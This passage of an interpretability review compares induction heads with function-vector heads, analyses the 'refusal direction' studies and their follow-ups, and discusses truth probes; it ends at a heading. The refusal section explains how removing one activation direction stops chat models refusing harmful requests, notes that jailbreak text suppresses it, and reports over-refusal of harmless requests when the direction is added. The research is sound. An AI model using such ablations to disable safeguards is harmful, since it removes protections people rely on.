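In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it substantially, and the difference between these two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The conclusions held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

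The token-loss difference showed nearly the opposite pattern. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' results on small models, but the two studies used different models, ablation methods and exclusion rules.

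Exclusion doesn't separate the two mechanisms completely. It protects only the top 2% of induction heads, and most function-vector heads have induction scores just below that cut-off, so the "function-vector" ablation also removes a good deal of induction. The function-vector heads protected during the induction ablation also have fairly high induction scores and might compensate for the removed heads. The experiment shows that a large model can still learn from examples without most of its strongest induction heads if it keeps a few function-vector heads, but it doesn't rule out a role for induction in few-shot learning.

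### Why the results don't conflict

Olsson and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, which is very repetitive. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) calculated that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. Copying can greatly improve the average loss on such data, even if it does little for a task like naming a country's capital. When Şahin and colleagues computed the token-loss difference only at positions where copying doesn't help, the sudden jump during training disappeared. So Olsson and colleagues could be right that induction heads drive the token-loss difference in small models, and Yin and Steinhardt could also be right that other heads drive few-shot accuracy in large ones.

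Crosbie and Shutova also used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain the disagreement. They did not spare function-vector heads, and losing those heads may have caused some of the damage they found. The difference in tasks may also matter. In their tasks, the correct label, "Foo" or "Bar", was always among the examples, so a model could answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation, require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. Repeating the Foo and Bar tasks while sparing function-vector heads would show how much each explanation contributes. Until then, Crosbie and Shutova's result holds for the heads they removed and the tasks they used, but "essential" in their title is too strong for few-shot learning in general.

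### Where function-vector heads come from

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

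Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures about why some heads' induction scores fall during training. The first is that these heads learn induction as a step toward a better mechanism, then abandon it. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, so their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided. They favored the first, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy. But it does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still form.

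Şahin and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, one normally and one with a method called HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once. HAPAX ignores a model's errors on any token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair, so the model gets little reward for learning to copy. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens ended up 66% below that of the normal model. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model scored 13.3% on this test and the normal model scored 93.7%. A control model that ignored an equal number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5% at the same point, so training on less text does not explain the drop.

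The HAPAX model still learned from examples. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks that call for new answers instead of copied ones, with five examples each. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. In some of these tasks the same answer can recur by chance among the examples, so they also ran a version that ruled this out. The normal model fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model scored 22.1%. Copying had evidently inflated the normal model's score. Its score fell most on tasks that ask for a judgment about a whole sentence, from 39.2% to 4.7%.

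Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and it began to learn from examples at about the same point in training as the normal model. Function-vector heads therefore don't require a sudden, strong wave of induction heads. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could still be true, because HAPAX did not eliminate induction. One of the HAPAX model's 128 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. Both models did poorly on most of the tasks. The main comparison used one training run of each, although two extra pairs of runs and a larger pair of models gave similar results.

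### Copying words instead of tokens

Whether induction heads score low depends on what counts as induction. The standard test uses random tokens, so it finds heads that copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, called concept-level induction heads, that copy whole words. If "windowpane" consists of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", a token-level head about to copy the word attends to "window", while a concept-level head attends to "ane". The concept-level head attends to the last token because models tend to store a word's meaning there.

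Feucht and colleagues identified concept-level heads by looking for those that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has produced the first. A head that does this probably carries the whole word. They then removed each kind of head from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked the models to copy or transform lists of ten items.

- Without token-level heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms.
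- Without concept-level heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense.
- Copying English words survived either removal, since either kind of head can do it.

With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama 3 8B was asked to copy a Python loop and instead wrote an equivalent list comprehension. The results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

Concept-level heads are related to function-vector heads but play a different role. In each of the two Llama models, the top-scoring concept-level head was also the top function-vector head, but the correlation across all heads was weak. Feucht and colleagues separated the roles by taking head outputs from one translation prompt and inserting them into another with a different word and different languages. Inserting the concept-level heads' outputs changed which word the model translated, while inserting the function-vector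 heads' outputs changed the language it answered in.

This limits what Yin and Steinhardt's negative result shows. They ranked induction heads by attention to random tokens, so their ablation largely tested token-level copying. A model without its top token-level heads may still match and retrieve whole words.

Yang and colleagues found that function-vector heads largely coincide with what they called symbolic induction heads, and conjectured that function-vector heads may perform a kind of induction over abstract patterns. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this in Gemma 2 2B with patterns such as ABA, where the last item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86%, while adding random vectors of the same size gave 0.5%. With the function vector added, removing seven symbolic induction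 heads reduced accuracy only to 65%, but removing nine "retrieval" heads, which fetch the item to output, reduced it to 13%. On the pattern ABB, removing the symbolic induction heads made no difference. A function vector can therefore replace much of what the symbolic heads supply, but the model still needs heads that find the answer in the prompt.

### How complete the simple mechanism is

Causal scrubbing, a strict form of resampling ablation, can further test the account in the four-token example. It replaces all activations that should not matter under the account with activations from another text. If the account is complete, the model's loss should stay the same.

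Researchers applied this test to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, on text where the last token made induction likely to help. The loss was normally 0.160, and it rose by 0.053 to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The simple account recovered only 35% of that increase. Its weakest part was the claim that the induction head's query depends on the current token alone, which recovered 51% when tested separately.

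The researchers then let the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, and accounted for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. The most complete version recovered 91%. So an induction head in this model compares short stretches of text, using information from several earlier heads. A head that does this can still pass the random-token test, so the result doesn't refute the original finding.

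### How the ablation method changes the answer

All of these comparisons depend on what an experimenter puts in place of a head's output. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, setting a particular head's output to zero reduced an internal signal for repeated text by 57%, but replacing it with the head's average output increased the signal by 7%. The 57% drop may therefore reflect the unfamiliar zero more than the missing information, so the drop alone is not good evidence that the head drives the signal. This experiment tested only one head in one layer.

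The method used to disable heads can also reverse a result about accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models that had to infer a hidden rule from four examples, such as labeling a pair of digits A if their sum exceeds 7. Among the heads most sensitive to the examples, some supported the correct answer, which Wang called writers, and others, called cancellers, pushed against it. Setting the writers' outputs to zero reduced accuracy in every model and task. Replacing those outputs with averages reduced accuracy for one family of rules but increased it for another, in which the label depends on whether a sum is divisible by a hidden number.

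Removing both groups of heads together can make it seem that neither matters. In Pythia 410M, removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29 nats. Removing both barely changed it.

The same thing could affect the negative result for induction heads, although Wang did not test them. Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in their normal model suppressed the correct token. If a group contains both copying and suppressing heads, their effects could partly cancel, which could help explain why removing the group has no more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt's three replacement methods wouldn't reveal this, because all three remove the group together. Researchers could detect it by ranking heads by their measured effect on the correct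 token and separately removing those that support it and those that suppress it.

Studies can also use similar labels for different procedures. Bajaj and colleagues followed Crosbie and Shutova's approach but describe their ablations as changes to a head's attention scores, while Crosbie and Shutova replaced the head's output. For their controls, Crosbie and Shutova drew random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, while Bajaj and colleagues excluded the 300 highest-scoring heads from the random sample. Both choices are reasonable, but "no worse than random" means something different in each study.

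### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how developers build and train a model. Kapl and colleagues applied ablation with exclusion to their ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the looped model that runs some layers twice, and the depth-grown model that gains layers by duplication. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But removing larger shares of the induction heads lowered both measures further in the looped and depth-grown models than in the ordinary one.

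Loss at each position shows where in the text the extra reliance matters. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function-vector heads leveled off after the early tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing as the text got longer. Losing induction heads eventually did more harm than losing function-vector heads in the looped and depth-grown models, but not in the ordinary model.

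Duplication offers a partial explanation for the depth-grown model's induction heads. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Those two were already good at induction before the first duplication, so growing the model copied that skill into later layers. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences between the models could be chance. Even so, a result from ordinary transformers may understate the role of induction in architectures that reuse their layers.

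### The claim that survives

Induction heads are a real mechanism for reusing earlier text. In small attention-only models, they account for almost all of the token-loss difference. In the larger models tested with exclusion, they still contribute more to it than function-vector heads do. Removing the highest-scoring induction heads can severely reduce few-shot accuracy when the correct label appears among the examples, although some of that drop may come from removing heads that serve both functions.

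In ordinary transformers with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy across a broad set of word tasks depends mainly on function-vector heads. This contradicts the claim that token-level induction heads account for most few-shot learning in large models.

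## Test for cause: the refusal direction

The broad claim about induction heads spread before anyone had tested it by intervening in large models. But when Arditi and colleagues studied the refusal direction, they intervened on every model they made claims about, and the effects were large. The disagreements since then have been about what such an intervention proves.

### From a circuit to a direction

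The project began as a search for a refusal circuit, the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that turn a harmful request into a refusal. The team used standard methods such as activation patching, which copies one component's activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, this work produced a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into refusal. Nanda later called the single direction a fallback idea, which Arditi had developed from partial results.

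The new hypothesis was that harmful requests, though they differ greatly in wording and topic, all produce the same intermediate signal in the residual stream, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is strong. Researchers can test this without knowing which components write the signal or how later layers turn it into words, which were both still open questions when the team published.

Two groups had already steered models with related directions in 2023, with weaker results. Zou and colleagues added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues computed a refusal direction from answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering with it changed which option the model picked but did not stop the model from refusing in free-form answers. The announcement post therefore called it unsurprising that adding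 a direction causes refusals. Its new finding was that removing one direction largely stopped refusals in free-form answers across many models.

### A test with two sides

If one signal drives refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones it would normally answer.

Either result alone would be weak evidence. Ablation can reduce refusals by damaging the model, since a model that writes nonsense doesn't refuse. Adding almost any large pattern to a chat model's activations may disrupt it, and a disrupted model may refuse by default. It's much harder to explain both results as disruption, because removing the direction stops refusals the model would normally make, and adding it causes refusals where the model would normally comply.

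Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding the direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from ten categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and 100 harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B then declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

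A hundred requests are enough to detect an effect this large. The standard error of a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* requests is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 5 percentage points when *p* is 0.5 and 3 points when it is 0.9. A fall from nearly 100% to a small fraction is many times larger than that. The same data can't show whether the direction matters slightly more in one model than in another.

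To check whether the ablation simply damaged the models, Arditi and colleagues gave them standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and math. Scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the changes were within the noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, dropping from 48.1% to 41.8% on grade-school math. The ablation did change more than whether a model refuses, because scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. This drop is not surprising, since some of the questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model's caution may help it score well.

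### Scoring the answers

Arditi and colleagues scored answers in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the answer contains any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For the safety score, Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to recognize harmful content, labels the answer safe or unsafe.

The two scores can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model without its refusal direction generated an answer that opened with an offer to help and then explained that the Earth is round. That answer is safe but contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching alone would count it as a success for the ablation. Other answers open with a refusal phrase and then give the harmful content, and phrase matching alone would count these as failures.

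Phrase lists can also become outdated as models change. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 50 responses from a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A phrase list detected only 36% of the refusals, while a model trained to judge safety detected 84%. If a phrase list misses that many refusals, an intervention could appear to abolish refusal when it had only changed the wording.

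Only the refusal score is informative for the harmless requests, because an answer about yoga is safe whether or not the model gives it.

### Choosing one direction from hundreds

The refusal direction is chosen from many candidates. Computing a difference in means at every layer and at several tokens near the end of the prompt gives hundreds of directions in a large model. Arditi and colleagues tried them all and kept the best, so the chosen direction may have come out ahead partly by chance.

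For example, suppose 200 candidates are all useless, and each randomly makes the model refuse or answer each of 32 borderline requests. A typical candidate will leave about 16 refusals. The luckiest will usually leave only 8 or 9, and a researcher who reported that number would seem to have cut refusals nearly in half. On new requests, the same candidate would leave about 16.

Arditi and colleagues therefore split their data three ways, with no request in more than one set.

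| Data | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 128 | 128 | Compute the candidate directions |
| Validation | 32 | 32 | Choose one candidate |
| Test | 100 | 100 | Measure the effect of the chosen direction |

They picked the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal on the validation requests, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely changed the model's behavior on harmless requests. They also excluded candidates so close to the output that removing them might only block particular words.

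To save computation, they made this choice without generating full answers. Each model opens its refusals with a small set of tokens, such as the "I" in "I cannot", so they added up the probabilities of those tokens to get *P* and calculated

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P)).

The metric is about 2.2 when *P* is 0.9 and about −2.2 when *P* is 0.1. The final test used complete answers to new requests, so the chosen direction had to work on requests and a measure that were not used to select it.

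Testing on separate data guards against chance results, but not against a bias that all three sets share. Here, the models refuse nearly every harmful request and answer nearly every harmless one, partly because Arditi and colleagues filtered out exceptions. The direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or some mixture, and in any of these cases it would do well on the test requests.

### Why "necessary and sufficient" does not mean "only"

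Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". This doesn't imply that a model has only one such direction, though many readers took it that way.

An invented model represents each request as two activations and refuses when their sum is above 2.5. Harmful requests have activations (2,2) and harmless ones have (0,0), so the difference in means is (2,2), with a length of about 2.83. The table shows what happens when an experimenter removes a direction from a harmful request's activations, or adds it at that length to a harmless request's activations.

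| Direction | Sum for the harmful request after removal | Sum for the harmless request after addition | Passes both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 2.83 | Yes |
| (0,1) | 2 | 2.83 | Yes |
| (0.71,0.71), the difference in means | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| (0.71,−0.71) | 4 | 0 | No |

The directions (1,0) and (0,1) are perpendicular, yet each is necessary and sufficient by this test, as is every direction between them. Subtracting averages finds only the diagonal direction, so a researcher who used only that method could easily conclude that the direction was unique.

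Whether a direction is necessary for refusal also depends on the requests tested. If an especially blatant request had activations (4,4), removing the direction (1,0) would leave a sum of 4, and the model would still refuse. Something similar happened in the real models. With their refusal direction removed, Llama 2 models gave far fewer harmful answers when the prompt included explicit safety instructions than when it didn't. The same instructions made little difference to Qwen models.

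### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for additional refusal directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model families. They started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step, instead of subtracting averages. They aimed for a direction that would make refusal more likely when added, and whose removal would make refusal less likely without changing answers to harmless requests.

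They then looked for whole regions of such directions. They trained a set of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N so that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

would also control refusal. A region of this shape is a cone, and Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone when all its directions control the same concept. In the invented model, the directions between (1,0) and (0,1) form a two-dimensional cone. The weights can't be negative because a mixture such as (0.71,−0.71) cancels itself out.

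They tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their residual streams are larger, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

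A five-dimensional cone does not by itself imply five mechanisms. If two directions *r* and *v* are perpendicular, removing *v* leaves the amount of *r* unchanged at that point in the model:

r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x, when r · v = 0.

But the next layer reads the altered activations and may write less of *r* as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference in means or a perpendicular refusal direction weakened the other in later layers. The two directions could be successive steps in the same process.

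They therefore used a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if removing either one leaves the other just as strongly present at every layer. They found several directions that came close to this. Removing any one of them reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did, although the effect shrank with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusal more than removing one, as expected if they act partly through separate mechanisms.

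The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms a model normally uses. They trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which they had produced by intervening on the original difference in means, so the new directions may partly be different ways to imitate the old one. A search through thousands of dimensions can also find a direction that has an effect when someone intervenes on it but plays little part in ordinary use. They did show that specially constructed input text could suppress one of the independent directions, but nobody has shown that the model's handling of everyday requests depends on it.

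Removing an optimized direction reduced TruthfulQA accuracy about 40% less, on average, than removing the original difference-in-means direction. Some of the side effects therefore seem to come from the extraction method rather than from the loss of refusal. This fits the original paper, which described its result as an existence proof and said it had not tried to find the best extraction method.

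### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four arise when a request treats the model as a human, needs an ability the model lacks, leaves out necessary information or has no definite answer. The last kind is the mistaken refusal of a harmless request.

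For each kind, they computed a difference in means between requests that the model should decline and requests that it should answer. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Gemma, the similarity between two kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. When Joad and colleagues recalculated a direction using different requests of the same kind, the similarity was above 0.95. Differences between kinds are therefore not just sampling noise.

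Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 alone can't settle whether the kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score close to 0, but ten of the 11 directions come from subtracting averages over the same pool of harmless requests, which creates similarity by itself. For example, if the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless requests are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless average then meet at 60 degrees, so their similarity is 0.5.

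Steering is a better test. Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, selected so that each model normally refused half of each group. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had only a modest effect on Llama and essentially none on Qwen.

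The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because all directions look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. With weaker steering, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Most of the directions can make the model refuse nearly everything, but some need stronger steering than others.

The directions also produced different kinds of answers. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a human, all its refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the answers said the request was unclear. Steering along safety directions mostly produced moral or legal objections. The answers matched the directions less closely in the other two models, Llama and Qwen. In both, for example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a human most often produced safety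 refusals.

Sparse autoencoders suggest an explanation. In each of three layers of Gemma, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished each kind of refusal from ordinary answers. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Steering along any of the directions may therefore activate a large set of shared features, while the remaining features affect the wording. Using the same pool of harmless requests for every list could inflate this overlap too. Repeating the analysis with several unrelated groups of requests that the model answers normally would help check this. If those groups showed a similar overlap, the shared features would have little to do with refusal.

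Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing a general safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reduced refusal much more broadly.

The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because the first test nearly eliminated safety refusals and another test in the same paper is hard to reconcile with that result. The other test used a pooled set of requests that each model normally refused, about two-thirds of them safety-related. Removing the general safety direction changed less than 15% of those refusals in every model. Joad and colleagues say they used interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish that they cause refusal. That caution seems right, and the 30% to 50% figure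 is best treated as a rough sign that the safety direction doesn't control every refusal.

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that controls whether a small model opens its answer with this kind of refusal. Suppressing the refusal did not bring out a hidden correct answer, and the same approach found no comparable direction that made answers correct. According to the paper, this is because a model can always begin with a refusal but needs a particular fact to answer correctly. Refusal may be an unusually easy behavior to control with one direction, and success with it is a poor guide to how well the method will work on other behaviors. It is unknown whether this direction is the same as the one for safety refusals.

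### Harm or refusal?

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, such as an innocent question containing the word "kill". They worked with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

They measured activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it, just before the model replies. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer.

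Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, activations for refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and activations for answered requests averaged −0.14.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests can cause refusals. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much weaker in the other two models. This seriously limits the two-sided test, because a direction that makes a model treat a request as harmful and one that simply makes it decline can both pass the addition side.

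Zhao and colleagues designed another test to distinguish the model's sense of harm from its tendency to refuse. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger sense of harm should then lead to "Certainly", normally a word of agreement, while a stronger tendency to refuse should lead to "No".

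| Request | Normal answer | Intervention | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add the direction | Shifts toward "Certainly" | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract the direction | Shifts toward "No" | Generally stays "Certainly" |

The results matched this prediction, and other versions of the question gave similar results. The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request, and the refusal direction mostly did not. However, the refusal direction could still contain some information about harm. If it did, the harm part would push the answer toward "Certainly" and the refusal part toward "No", and the answer would show only which was stronger.

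Training can also separate refusal from a model's internal measure of harmfulness. After Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but this measure hardly changed.

Zhao's results suggest that the direction Arditi and colleagues found mainly represents refusal, since they took it from the tokens after the request. The effects of text designed to defeat refusals also support this interpretation. In Qwen 1.8B, such text strongly suppressed the direction. But Zou and colleagues had found that such text barely affected how well their harmfulness directions identified harmful requests, even as the model they tested refused less often.

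But Joad and colleagues found evidence against this interpretation in Gemma-2-9B. They computed one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it refused, subtracting from each the average for harmless requests that it answered. If the first direction represented refusal in general, the two should be similar. Their similarity was only about 0.1 in the main comparison, though it reached about 0.4 with other data. Joad and colleagues also measured just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that refused harmless requests group with refused harmful ones in their three models. The models and data differ, so the direction may represent different things in different models.

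### What remains of the title claim

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" is true in the sense that one direction was enough to pass both sides of the test in each of the 13 chat models. "Single" refers to the number of directions used in the intervention, and the cones show that other directions could do the same job. The claim also doesn't cover every reason a model may decline.

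The name "refusal direction" is also more specific than the evidence supports. Arditi and colleagues used it to describe what the direction does, and warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Later experiments have made that caveat more important. Researchers may not need to know which interpretation is correct to switch refusals on or off in these models, but they do need to know if they want to use the direction to detect harmful requests, because a direction that represents only the decision to refuse would miss every harmful request that the model is about to answer.

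"Mediated" is the least complete part of the claim, because the interventions do not show how a model computes the direction from a request or turns it into a refusal. In the model Yang and colleagues studied, which writes out its reasoning, refusal depended on that reasoning as well as on the direction, and each could partly sustain refusal when the other had changed. Arditi and colleagues had said that their result might not extend to larger, proprietary or future models, so it takes replication to learn whether it holds in newer models and other languages.

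## Test on unlike data: linear representations of truth

A direction that tracks only something correlated with refusal can still switch refusals on and off. A truth probe has to be more exact, because its main use would be on statements whose truth nobody has checked. If it detects something that is only correlated with truth, it will fail where that correlation doesn't hold, and its users will have no labels to check it against. Researchers can find such failures beforehand by testing a probe on data unlike its training data.

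### Six topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They recorded a model's activations for each statement and trained a classifier on five topics at a time, then tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. When asked directly, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7B was only about 54% accurate.

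Holding out a topic stops a classifier from passing by memorizing facts about cities or elements. But nearly all the statements were affirmative. On a short list of extra sentences, the classifier correctly rejected "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". A classifier that took "not" as a sign of falsehood would also have rejected both.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent across the three layers they tried. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

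| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after adding the other topic's negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

A classifier that had learned nothing relevant to negated statements would score about 50% on them. This one scored 37%, so reversing its answers would have made it 63% accurate. It had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but tends to correlate with falsehood in negated ones.

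The results in the last column look even worse, because the training data for that test also included the affirmative versions of the statements being tested. However, for the scientific facts, the researchers had added only 550 negated statements to more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so a classifier could fit the training data well overall without fitting the negated statements, which made up about 3% of it.

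### What a probe can learn instead

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to recognize the background, and then call a cow on sand a camel. For statements about cities, the equivalent of the background could be how closely the two names in a statement are associated.

| Statement | True? | Closely associated names? |
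|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe that detects association gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong. Testing it on a thousand more affirmative statements about cities would not reveal the mistake.

Association is one of the easier properties to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also list others, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or written in the style of Wikipedia. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those statements have all these properties. Imperfect labels add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which many textbooks repeat but is not strictly true. If that statement is labeled true, a probe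 for what textbooks contain will do better on it than a probe for truth.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not show what the model relies on. If an investor is always wrong about the stock market, reversing his predictions gives accurate forecasts, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. Similarly, a probe can extract truth from activations that the model uses for something else, and only an intervention can rule this out.

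### Plain statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark addressed both problems. They wrote simple statements from templates about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. They removed some obvious shortcuts. For example, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. When they joined two statements with "and", each was independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the joined statements were true.

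The most useful part of the design was its inclusion of opposite statements. The city and translation statements had negated versions, and the statements that one number is larger than another had counterparts with "smaller". Negation also separates truth from probability, because after "The city of Paris is not in", a language model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the statement false. The table shows how truth correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text.

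| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 |

As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 texts that made no factual claims of this kind. Each text ended with either a model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be less probable as text than false ones. The probes trained on true and false statements therefore detected something that the control probes did not.

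Probes often transferred well between topics in the larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, every type of probe trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, although the two sets differ in both topic and sentence structure. This result is impressive but not decisive, because a probe for probable text also succeeds on affirmative translations. Better evidence comes from adding negated statements about cities to a training set of affirmative ones. This mainly improved accuracy on negated translations, where probability is a misleading guide to truth.

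The results also depended on model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements for "larger" was the opposite of the one for "smaller". In the 70B model, both sets separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text and larger ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

### Making false statements count as true

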